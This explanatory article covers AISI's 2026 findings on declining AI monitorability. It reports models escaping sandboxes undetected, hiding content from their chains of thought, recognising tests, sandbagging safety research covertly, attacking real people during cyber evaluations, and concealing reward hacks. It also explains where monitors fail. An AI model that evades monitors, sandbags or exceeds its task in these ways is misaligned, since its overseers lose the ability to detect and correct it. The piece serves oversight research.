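# What the UK AI Security Institute concluded about overseeing AI systems that are becoming harder to monitor

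## What AISI published and what monitoring an AI system means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models. On 2 December 2026 it reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. Its pre-release tests, which it summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. However, AISI's researchers see no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

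An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reviews what the agent does and flags or blocks anything that looks harmful. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that staff use inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Monitorability is, roughly, how well a monitor can detect an AI system's misbehaviour from the evidence available to it. If monitorability falls, a safeguard that developers already rely on heavily becomes weaker.

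### A research body, not a regulator

AISI studies the risks of advanced AI so that governments can act on them. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. AI companies let it test leading models before their public release, and most of the evidence in the December documents comes from that access.

AISI used to be part of the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, and the footer of its website still names that department. The government dissolved the department in 2026, and three others took over its duties. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the reorganisation described in the official *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The government's web page for the *AI Security Institute* now lists it there.

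AISI does not regulate developers. When it was still the AI Safety Institute, a description on the UK Parliament website said that it "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) offered the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, but said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", the companies that build the most capable models. AISI's findings can still reach the public through those companies. For instance, the technology site The Stack reported that OpenAI included AISI's independent review of how far people can monitor GPT-6 Astra in the model card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model.

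### The December documents and the forecast behind them

AISI published three documents on 2 December, for different readers. The blog post summarises the findings, compares them with what others have reported, and explains what they mean for oversight. The technical report, by eight AISI researchers, presents the evidence. Since May 2026, they have tracked the properties that monitorability depends on each time AISI tested a new model before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is for people new to the subject and explains how monitoring works, why it is difficult and how good practice can help. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits, a caution that applies to the other two documents as well.

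The December results follow up a prediction that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues made in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*. They mapped how people oversee AI systems and assessed how that is likely to change. They used "oversight" to mean auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. For each source of evidence, they asked which properties of today's models oversight relies on, how those properties could degrade and what might preserve them. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are "likely to erode, absent effective intervention".

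That forecast was a matter of judgement. The team identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and rated each for likelihood and severity. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Taylor explained that "likely" meant a 55 to 75 per cent chance of reaching the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research and development. In the post introducing its May report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judged that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". The December report supports part of the forecast with measurements. Four of the five people who wrote the May report also worked on the December one, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

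### Why AISI ties oversight to unsolved alignment

AISI argues that AI systems need oversight because nobody has solved alignment, the work of making them reliably behave as their developers intend. Developers cannot yet guarantee in advance how an agent will behave. If they could, monitoring would be a backup against rare faults. Agents are also taking on longer tasks with more autonomy, so somebody has to be able to see what an agent is doing in time to stop it, and to work out afterwards what went wrong. This need grows with the agent's access. AISI's primer lists critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research as settings where an agent that makes mistakes or exceeds its instructions could do serious harm.

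In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before it resumed most of its testing, it tightened controls on internet access, reassessed how it designs the tests and began to monitor them in real time.

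### How a monitored agent works

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault that makes discount codes expire an hour too early. The agent first writes that the fault may lie in how the program handles time zones, that it should look at the file that checks expiry dates, and that it should run the shop's automated tests after any change. This text is the agent's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

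The agent then issues a tool call, which is an instruction to another piece of software, in this case to open the file. After reasoning about the contents, it issues another call to edit a line and another to run the tests. A small repair might take a few such rounds, but a large project can take hundreds, and few programmers would want to read them all.

The monitor reads the record as it grows. Its operator tells it the task and what kinds of behaviour to look for, and it judges how suspicious the record looks for each step or batch of steps. To prevent an action, such as sending a file outside the organisation, it must make that judgement before the action takes effect. A later review can still help an investigator.

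Suppose that, midway through the repair, the agent issues a command to copy the shop's customer database to an outside server, which the task doesn't require. The monitor raises an alert, and what happens next depends on how the operator has set up the system. An automatic safeguard may block the command, undo what the agent has already done, or have the model generate the step again. Or the agent may pause while a person reviews the record and decides what to do. The alert helps only if a safeguard or a person acts on it, so the monitor is just one part of the defence.

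The copied database is an easy case because the action itself shows that something is wrong. A command to open the file that holds the database password is harder to judge. The agent might need the password to run the tests, or it might be preparing to do something the programmer never asked for. Flagging every such command would give human reviewers too many false alarms, but ignoring them all would miss the occasional real problem. The monitor needs better evidence than the command alone to tell harmless commands from real problems.

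### Three kinds of evidence

A monitor can draw on the agent's actions, its chain of thought or the model's internal states.

Actions are the tool calls an agent makes and the outputs it produces, and an action-only monitor checks nothing else. Taylor describes this as a floor for oversight, which gives basic protection on tasks where a harmful action is plainly incriminating but is not sufficient on its own. Actions are valuable evidence because an agent can cause harm in the outside world, such as copying the database, only through them. But an action often looks the same whatever the agent's reason for it, as with the password file.

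The chain of thought can supply the missing purpose. If the agent has written that it needs the password to start the test database, the monitor can compare that with what the agent does next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AISI, several AI developers and other organisations, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, because some AI systems "think" in human language and a monitor can look there for the intent to misbehave. The paper also warned that the method is imperfect and, like every other known method of oversight, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. A year later Taylor ranked the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, useful for catching models that exploit flaws in how their developers score them or that change their behaviour when tested. A monitor that reads only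 this text is called a reasoning-only monitor, and one that reads both the text and the actions is called a full-trajectory monitor.

Much of AISI's concern stems from the fact that the chain of thought is text the model writes, and may not be a complete account of the computation that produces the model's behaviour. Its value as evidence depends on the model writing out the relevant reasoning legibly and honestly. Today's models often do, but AISI calls this a contingent property that may not hold as developers build new systems.

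Internal states are the closest a monitor can get to the model's computation. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect patterns in the activations that tend to accompany something of interest, such as a false statement. Methods that look inside the model in this way are called white-box methods. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use linear probes in some products, but more advanced techniques remain experimental and are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. In the password file example, an operator today would therefore get most of its evidence from the other two sources.

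The May report groups the sources of evidence somewhat differently. It counts the way a model stores memories and training that makes a model more honest about its own conduct as separate sources, and AISI's accompanying post adds the messages that agents send one another. These matter for the longer-term forecast, while the AI monitors in the December technical report read actions and chain of thought.

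### What monitorability means

AISI's primer defines monitorability as how far people can work out, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working properly. OpenAI's researchers had earlier defined it as how reliably people can pick out particular things about a model's behaviour, for example whether it will cause harm. Pachocki and a team at OpenAI quote this earlier definition in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

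The two definitions are similar, but OpenAI's concerns how well an observer can identify a chosen aspect of behaviour. The same model may therefore be easy to monitor for data theft and hard to monitor for a subtle flaw slipped into a program. AISI's definition is open-ended and covers honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. It would include an agent accidentally breaking every discount code in the shop, even if nobody had thought to ask about discount codes beforehand. This is closer to what an operator wants, but harder to quantify.

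The December blog post treats monitorability more narrowly, as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. Researchers can test this by having a model attempt something forbidden in a simulated environment and counting how often the monitor notices. The count depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor, or one with more to read, may catch what another misses. A low score therefore does not by itself show whether the problem lies with the model or the monitor.

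Researchers also cannot count the misbehaviour that monitors miss in ordinary use, because nobody has a full list of it. They therefore track properties that should make a model easier or harder to monitor, such as how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains when told to. Pachocki and the OpenAI team use both measures and call them imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

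## What AISI found to be weakening

AISI measured both proxies in the models it tested before release. It also ran a test closer to real monitoring, in which models tried to escape a restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions. In addition, it looked at how often models recognise that they may be in a test. 凤凰网科技 reported the results on 3 December, with figures for everything except control of the reasoning text.

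### Solving problems without written working

AISI's researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before it could solve only problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes or less.

The minutes are an estimate of how long the student would need, used as a measure of how hard a problem is. The model itself may take only seconds. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. When it writes out its reasoning, it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and build on it. Without that text, it has to fit the whole solution into the computation behind the answer.

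This limit helps a monitor because when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to write down its reasoning to succeed, and the monitor can read it. This is needed reasoning. For example, if the agent at the online shop were planning to copy the customer database in a way that looked like a routine backup, the plan would appear in its chain of thought if the model couldn't work it out without writing. Otherwise, the chain of thought might contain only the repair to the discount codes. So as no-CoT capability rises, there are fewer tasks on which a monitor can count on seeing the reasoning. On other tasks, models may still write out their reasoning, but the monitor depends on them choosing to do so.

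An independent analysis from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, supports the view that Astra is far ahead of earlier models, but also shows how uncertain the estimates in minutes are. The researchers, who had built a test suite called Think Fast, ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks, told it to answer immediately, and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning. They then estimated its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of problem, measured by how long a human would take, that the model gets right half the time. They put this between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They noted that AISI's estimate at that point, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

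The team found the horizon by fitting the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s). Here p is the share of problems solved after a correction for lucky guesses, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Their main fit for short-answer tasks gave an h of 18.7 minutes and a gentle slope, with an s of about 0.55. On that curve, Astra solves 80 per cent of problems that take a person a minute and a half and about a third of those that take an hour, so it can solve some problems well beyond the horizon without writing out its reasoning.

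Think Fast had too few hard problems left to estimate Astra's horizon well. Astra scored 98 per cent or more on ten of the sets, and a fit to the real data alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours with no useful upper limit. The team lowered the estimate to 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, between 2 and 96 hours long, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. One reader objected that nothing in the data justified this assumption. The team replied that a curve fitted to tasks the model has already mastered is not very informative either, and that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles. Dropping the mastered sets instead gave 9 minutes, though this probably biases the estimate downwards.

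The raw scores don't depend on any of this. Astra did at least as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39 to 77 per cent. On a task where a model follows a chain of up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, GPT-5.5 got 63 per cent right and Astra got them all right. Like AISI's researchers, the Think Fast team underestimated the pace. Their median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

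Astra's horizon varies by subject, so AISI's figure does not mean 40 minutes of unwritten planning on every subject. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a horizon of about 24 minutes on competition mathematics alone, with a range of 17 to 41. The horizon is about a minute and a half for sudoku and about 15 seconds for KenKen, another number puzzle. Mathematics seems to be one of Astra's better subjects. The suite also includes open-ended questions about strategic scheming, which are closer to what worries AISI. Accuracy on these rose from 36 to 85 per cent, though there were only 97 questions.

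Readers who commented on the analysis disagreed about what a model could do with such a horizon. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help, and that an agent on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project if AI companies are competent and the scores are genuine, but doubted both conditions. The answer depends largely on whether a model can divide a harmful plan into parts that each fit within its horizon and keep track of them without writing anything revealing. AISI's mathematics test doesn't measure this, because each problem stands alone.

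The team also found that text can help a model without containing any reasoning. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens let it do more computation. The numbers helped much less or not at all on most of the other tasks they tried.

### Leaving things out of the reasoning

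Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may have some control over what appears there. AISI told models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

As recently as March 2026, models were bad at this kind of control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or to write only in lowercase. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. OpenAI found the low level of control reassuring, but said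 it didn't know what caused it or whether it would last, and proposed the test as an early warning. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki and the OpenAI team have since found that some kinds of training can increase this control.

The trouble with long reasoning also appeared in OpenAI's tests, where control fell as models reasoned for longer. One possible reason is that a small error rate adds up over a long task. If a model had a 3 per cent chance of letting the forbidden content slip into every thousand words, it would get through a thousand words cleanly 97 per cent of the time, but through 40,000 words only about 30 per cent of the time (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that slips are independent of one another, which real ones may not be. Even when a model does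 slip, the monitor still has to notice it somewhere in those 40,000 words.

A model's control over its chain of thought becomes more of a problem as its no-CoT capability rises. If a model leaves out a step that it can't do without writing it down, it will probably get the task wrong. As it becomes able to do more steps unwritten, it can leave out more of them without hurting its performance. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, commented on AISI's tests of Astra in September. In a post quoted by The Stack, he said that both abilities could help the model avoid detection.

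AISI's result applies to models explicitly told to leave something out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Such a figure would be hard to produce because, without a banned topic to search for, researchers would have to know what the model had worked out but not written down. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its own test, saying it would ideally study models that pursue bad goals of their own accord and see whether they can hide it. Instructions about keywords and lowercase letters are a practical substitute, but they may overstate or understate that ability.

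### Escaping a simulated sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach and do. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while an action-only monitor checked what they did.

In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US developer Anthropic, escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. 凤凰网科技 reports that the rate for earlier models was below 15 per cent. The newest model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT, had a rate of 32 per cent. AISI has not said who developed it.

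The 45 per cent excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its total. If the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as it did overall, it attempted an escape in 36 per cent of runs there and escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent (45 per cent of 36).

The higher figure is the better guide to what Mythos 5.2 can do when it tries, while the lower one is the better guide to how often an instruction to escape led to an unnoticed escape in this test. Only the higher figure can be compared with results for earlier models, because 凤凰网科技 does not report how often those models refused. If an earlier model never refused and succeeded in 14 per cent of its attempts, its overall rate would also be 14 per cent, almost the same as that of Mythos 5.2. AISI's result therefore shows that recent models are better at escaping unnoticed when they try, but not that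 unnoticed escapes have become three times as common.

The monitor may not have caught all of the other 55 per cent of attempts, because some may have failed without setting off an alert. Its recall, the share of real misbehaviour that it catches, was therefore at most 55 per cent for Mythos 5.2 in this sandbox. Recall also depends on how readily the monitor raises an alert.

The monitor did much better when an escape required the most complex actions, catching almost all of those cases. This may be because a longer or stranger series of actions gives a monitor more to notice. If so, operators can make a monitor more effective by making the sandbox harder to leave, and the 45 per cent is a poor guide to well-protected systems. AISI's figures also don't rise steadily, since DERWENT is newer than Mythos 5.2 but scored lower. Both models still scored more than twice as high as any earlier one.

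### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

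Researchers test a model to learn how it will behave outside tests. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the results make it look safer than it is. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it takes its surroundings for a simulation and does something there that it would not do to real people.

AISI has reason to be wary of that second, more comforting reading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the incident in AISI's own cyber evaluations, in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services that its targets rely on. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that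 an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also suggest that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would have to judge whether the innocent explanation it found there was true.

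The 96 per cent figure is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test, which does not mean that it concluded it was, or acted differently as a result. Comparing these runs with the rest could help show whether there was an effect, but only about 4 runs in 100 are left for the comparison. The figure also comes from a single test, and a more realistic one might give a lower rate.

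Researchers usually learn that a model has recognised a test from its written reasoning. That evidence may disappear as models gain control over their chains of thought and need to write less. A fall from 96 per cent in a future model could mean that the tests had become more convincing, or only that the model had stopped writing down its suspicions.

### What models can do and what they tend to do

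In three of these tests, AISI told the models to do what it was measuring: answer without written reasoning, leave content out of their reasoning, or try to escape. The results therefore mainly show what models can do when they try, rather than what they tend to do without such instructions. A model could be very good at escaping unnoticed but never attempt it in ordinary use.

The test conditions make AISI's figures less representative of everyday use. 凤凰网科技 reports that the sandbox test used pre-release models with their safeguards off. Customers would normally use versions with safeguards on. In the tests of controllability and evaluation awareness, AISI could read the models' reasoning directly. An operator who sees only a summary of it, or none of it, has less information than AISI did.

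Ability is still worth measuring separately, because an operator wants a monitor to work in the rare case where the agent tries something harmful, whether through misalignment or misuse. AISI's result gives good reason to expect that a model like Mythos 5.2 would often succeed in such a case when the environment is weakly protected and the monitor is action-only. The result doesn't estimate how often such cases would arise.

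Mythos 5.2 refused 64 per cent of the requests even with its safeguards off, which is some evidence about its inclination. But refusing an instruction doesn't show what the model would do to reach a goal of its own, and a model that recognises tests may refuse more often in them. AISI has studied inclination more directly in its sabotage tests, where Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and was significantly more likely to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. These differences between models from one company suggest that inclination need not rise with ability. AISI named evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios as limitations of the tests.

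Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. The model may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, or the researchers may fail to find the instructions that bring out its best performance. Because a model that fails to escape unnoticed in a test may still be able to do so, a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that a monitor can miss it.

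## What each kind of monitoring can still catch

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网科技 reports that monitors may in future reliably catch less misbehaviour from actions alone or from written reasoning alone.

How much each kind of evidence helps depends on the misbehaviour. AISI's primer lists both unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect. An unauthorised action leaves a command in the record, whatever the agent was thinking, but an unapproved strategy may leave only a series of permitted commands.

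### Reasoning a model has to write

Monitoring is strongest today when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, because this doesn't rely on the model's good intentions. Taylor and colleagues call this protection necessity-based monitorability, and in their May report they already expected it to degrade.

OpenAI tested how far the protection extends in GPT-6 Astra by giving the model mathematics problems to solve on the side without alerting a monitor. According to the model card, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra could solve the problems, but a full-trajectory monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected this work every time. OpenAI also found no case where Astra evaded monitoring on a task it couldn't do without a chain of thought. It concluded that Astra probably can't hide the reasoning it needs in text about something else, so the risk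 of evasion may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that last step. Even if a model needs to write things down to misbehave, its notes may not need to be incriminating. The commentary compares this to a revolutionary who can still write train times and the price of eggs in a notebook the secret police will read. In the online shop, an agent planning to steal the customer database might have to work out in writing how large it is and when the backups run, but an honest agent in charge of backups would write the same notes.

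The objection seems right, and it makes the protection narrower than OpenAI's wording suggests. When a model has to write out some of its reasoning to carry out a plan, a monitor reading that reasoning can catch the plan only if the part the model has to write reveals it. The mathematics test couldn't show how often that happens, because the forbidden task was the reasoning itself and the monitor had a hint about what kind of thing to look for. An operator watching for theft, sabotage and anything else that might go wrong has no such hint.

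AISI thinks monitoring still works well on misbehaviour that takes long reasoning, and one of OpenAI's tests is consistent with this. Astra had guidance on how to carry out a hidden task, and it reliably hid the task from a monitor that saw only its reasoning, up to roughly 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Beyond that, its success fell quickly.

The number of tasks that require written reasoning is also uncertain. When AISI first estimated Astra's no-CoT capability, for the model card, it warned that the figure might be inflated because Astra could have been trained on the test problems. If so, more tasks require written reasoning than the estimate implies.

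### Reasoning a model chooses to share

Models also write down a good deal of reasoning that they could have left out, which helps monitors catch honest mistakes and clumsy misbehaviour. They share it because training has made them inclined to, and that inclination is part of what developers mean by alignment. A model that has come to pursue something its developers would stop has a reason to share less, so the evidence may disappear in the very cases the operator installed the monitor to catch. More computing power or a better prompt won't fix this weakness in a monitor that depends on such reasoning.

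A smoke alarm on the same circuit as a faulty heater has the same problem, because it may pass every monthly test and still lose power when the heater starts a fire.

OpenAI's results for Astra are similar. When OpenAI told the model that a reasoning-only monitor was present, the monitor's recall reportedly fell from 100 per cent to between 17 and 50 per cent. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote that Astra can shorten its chain of thought disproportionately when it knows about the monitor. The commentary adds that this happened when the model was attempting something bad, and interprets it as a sign that Astra knows which of its actions people would object to. A less dramatic explanation is that the model had learned from its training text what monitors look for.

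According to the same commentary, Astra's monitorability declined mainly on tests where the model might have an incentive to hide its reasoning, such as those involving destructive actions, sabotage or health questions. On some other tests, monitorability stayed almost perfect. An average over all the tests would therefore overstate how well the monitor works on the cases that matter most.

Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought than its predecessors had. When its chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about their content 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

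OpenAI's models were late to acquire this ability. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) reported that even weaker Gemini models have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any model current in October. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test didn't yet exist. Anthropic's Claude models also had far more control than OpenAI's until Astra caught up, and the Mythos models usually have more than the Opus models. The commentary on Astra suggests that Anthropic may have caused this by accidentally training on the chain of thought. So the low scores that OpenAI published for its own models in March, though reassuring, were never a good guide to the whole industry.

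Google measured the effect of such training in a small run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Cheng quotes the description of this run in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

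If there were 100 hacks at the start of training, about 89 would appear in the model's reasoning and 11 would not. If the number of hacks then rose by 26 per cent, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, of which about 80 would appear in the reasoning and 46 would not. A developer who counted only the hacks in the reasoning would see a fall of 10 per cent and might think the training was working, although the model was cheating about a quarter more often.

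### Actions that give themselves away

An action-only monitor works best when the forbidden act is itself visible, as with the copied customer database. In such cases, it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. When Astra tried to escape a sandbox in one test, it often kept its intention out of its reasoning if it reasoned only briefly, but it had great difficulty evading action monitoring. Action-only monitors reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models. AISI's own sandbox test had less encouraging results for weakly protected systems.

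In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra had an ordinary coding task and a sabotage task to complete without the monitor noticing. OpenAI tried reasoning-only, action-only and full-trajectory monitors, as well as its production system, which ranks alerts by urgency. Even with a step-by-step guide to the sabotage, Astra mostly failed to get past close monitoring of its actions. Against the production system, it was good at avoiding top-priority alerts but worse at avoiding those one level down. The system therefore flagged much of the sabotage, but this protects the operator only if somebody acts on the second-level alerts in time. OpenAI also reported a "non-negligible evasion rate" against its internal monitors on some other sabotage tasks.

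These results come from OpenAI alone. AISI didn't finish testing Astra as an agent before the model card was published, and according to the card, this left the institute less clear about how the model might get past monitors in practice.

### Work that is quietly worse

Actions are much weaker evidence when an AI misbehaves by doing a permitted task badly. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find ways to make a monitor more accurate. Using only permitted commands, the agent runs a dozen experiments, chooses poor settings for the promising ones and reports that nothing helped. A reviewer could repeat the experiments and find better settings, but that would mean redoing much of the research, and the poor settings could still have been an ordinary mistake.

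Sabotaged research is therefore hard to tell from bad research. A gamed evaluation can be even harder to detect, because the monitor sees a model behaving well. In both cases, the main clue is the agent's reason for acting as it did. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases.

OpenAI reportedly says that Astra underperformed on internal safety research without anyone telling it to, and that in most cases its reasoning gave no sign of intent. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams as writing that Astra can sandbag without detection and that it feels as though the model sometimes does.

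The lack of any sign of intent could mean that Astra had none. Safety research may be harder for Astra than the work OpenAI compared it with, or the model may have put in less effort for reasons unrelated to safety. But when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, the model evaded even monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

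Innocent-looking reasoning is more informative when the monitor would probably have caught a deliberate attempt to do badly. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the poor work was deliberate. If a deliberate attempt would show in the reasoning 90 per cent of the time, and honest work never looks deliberate, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent (0.02 / 0.82). If a deliberate attempt would show only 30 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 15 per cent (0.14 / 0.94). The figures are invented, but Astra's ability to sandbag covertly puts OpenAI nearer to the second case. OpenAI's report is weak evidence that Astra meant to do badly, and the innocent-looking reasoning does little to rule that out.

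A model that deliberately underperforms has to do so consistently to avoid detection. The commentary on Astra argues that researchers could catch it by comparing its results across many tasks and looking for failures that don't fit its known abilities. This should work best on tasks with a settled standard, such as exam questions or routine programming. It will be harder in new research, where nobody knows how well the model should have done.

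Attempts to count gamed evaluations have a similar limitation. OpenAI's model card for Astra uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is supposed to show. OpenAI measures both only where they appear in the chain of thought, so the count leaves out cases where a model works out what the graders want without writing about it.

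Experts also disagree about how much can be concluded when a model is caught misbehaving in a staged test. Taylor and colleagues list as an unresolved question whether "misalignment honeypots", scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, yield meaningful evidence.

### Internal states are not ready to take over

A monitor that could reliably read a model's activations would help most where there is the least other evidence. It might detect a plan that the model never wrote down, or show that the model internally represented a better answer than the one it gave. But AISI's researchers don't think methods more advanced than simple linear probes are ready for this.

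Probes have to learn from examples, which can be hard to get. Researchers can easily collect false statements about geography, because they know which statements are false, but they have few or no confirmed cases of spontaneous sandbagging. They can tell a model to sandbag and train the probe on the result, but the model's activations may differ from those of a model that sandbags without being told to.

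OpenAI cannot soon switch from monitoring the chain of thought to monitoring activations. Pachocki and the OpenAI team accept that monitoring can draw on activations, but write that they have so far also relied on the chain of thought. The model card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives that OpenAI is still investigating. For now, internal states can supplement the other two kinds of evidence in a few well-understood cases.

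### Why combining monitors helps

Before Astra, OpenAI's research gave operators good reason to rely on monitoring the chain of thought. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers also found that giving a weak monitor more compute makes it better at overseeing a strong agent, and that the added compute helps more if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. But Bengio and colleagues recommended using such monitoring alongside other safety methods, not in place of them.

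AISI cites developers' findings alongside its own, and two of the developers' results show how much combining monitors can add. Gemini 4 Argon reportedly evaded an action-only monitor in 77.6 per cent of sabotage runs, but it evaded both that monitor and a reasoning-only monitor in only about 10 per cent of the same runs. The reasoning-only monitor therefore caught about 87 per cent of the runs that the action-only monitor missed (1 − 10 / 77.6 ≈ 0.87).

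Argon's sabotage was evidently hard to detect from its actions but easy to detect from its reasoning. Combining action and reasoning monitors helps most in cases like this, because each catches what the other misses.

It would be a mistake to take the 13 per cent as the second monitor's general miss rate and multiply it by the miss rate of some other monitor. The share of attempts that escape two monitors is

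P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last term equals the second monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past the first monitor is just as likely as any other to get past the second. That is often untrue, which matters for any safety case that depends on several monitors. Suppose half of all sabotage attempts are crude and half are subtle, and that two monitors each miss 10 per cent of the crude attempts and 90 per cent of the subtle ones. Each monitor misses half of the attempts overall, but 41 per cent escape both (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41), rather than the 25 per cent that multiplying their overall miss rates would give, because the subtle attempts tend to get past both. Two monitors built from the same model may also share its blind spots.

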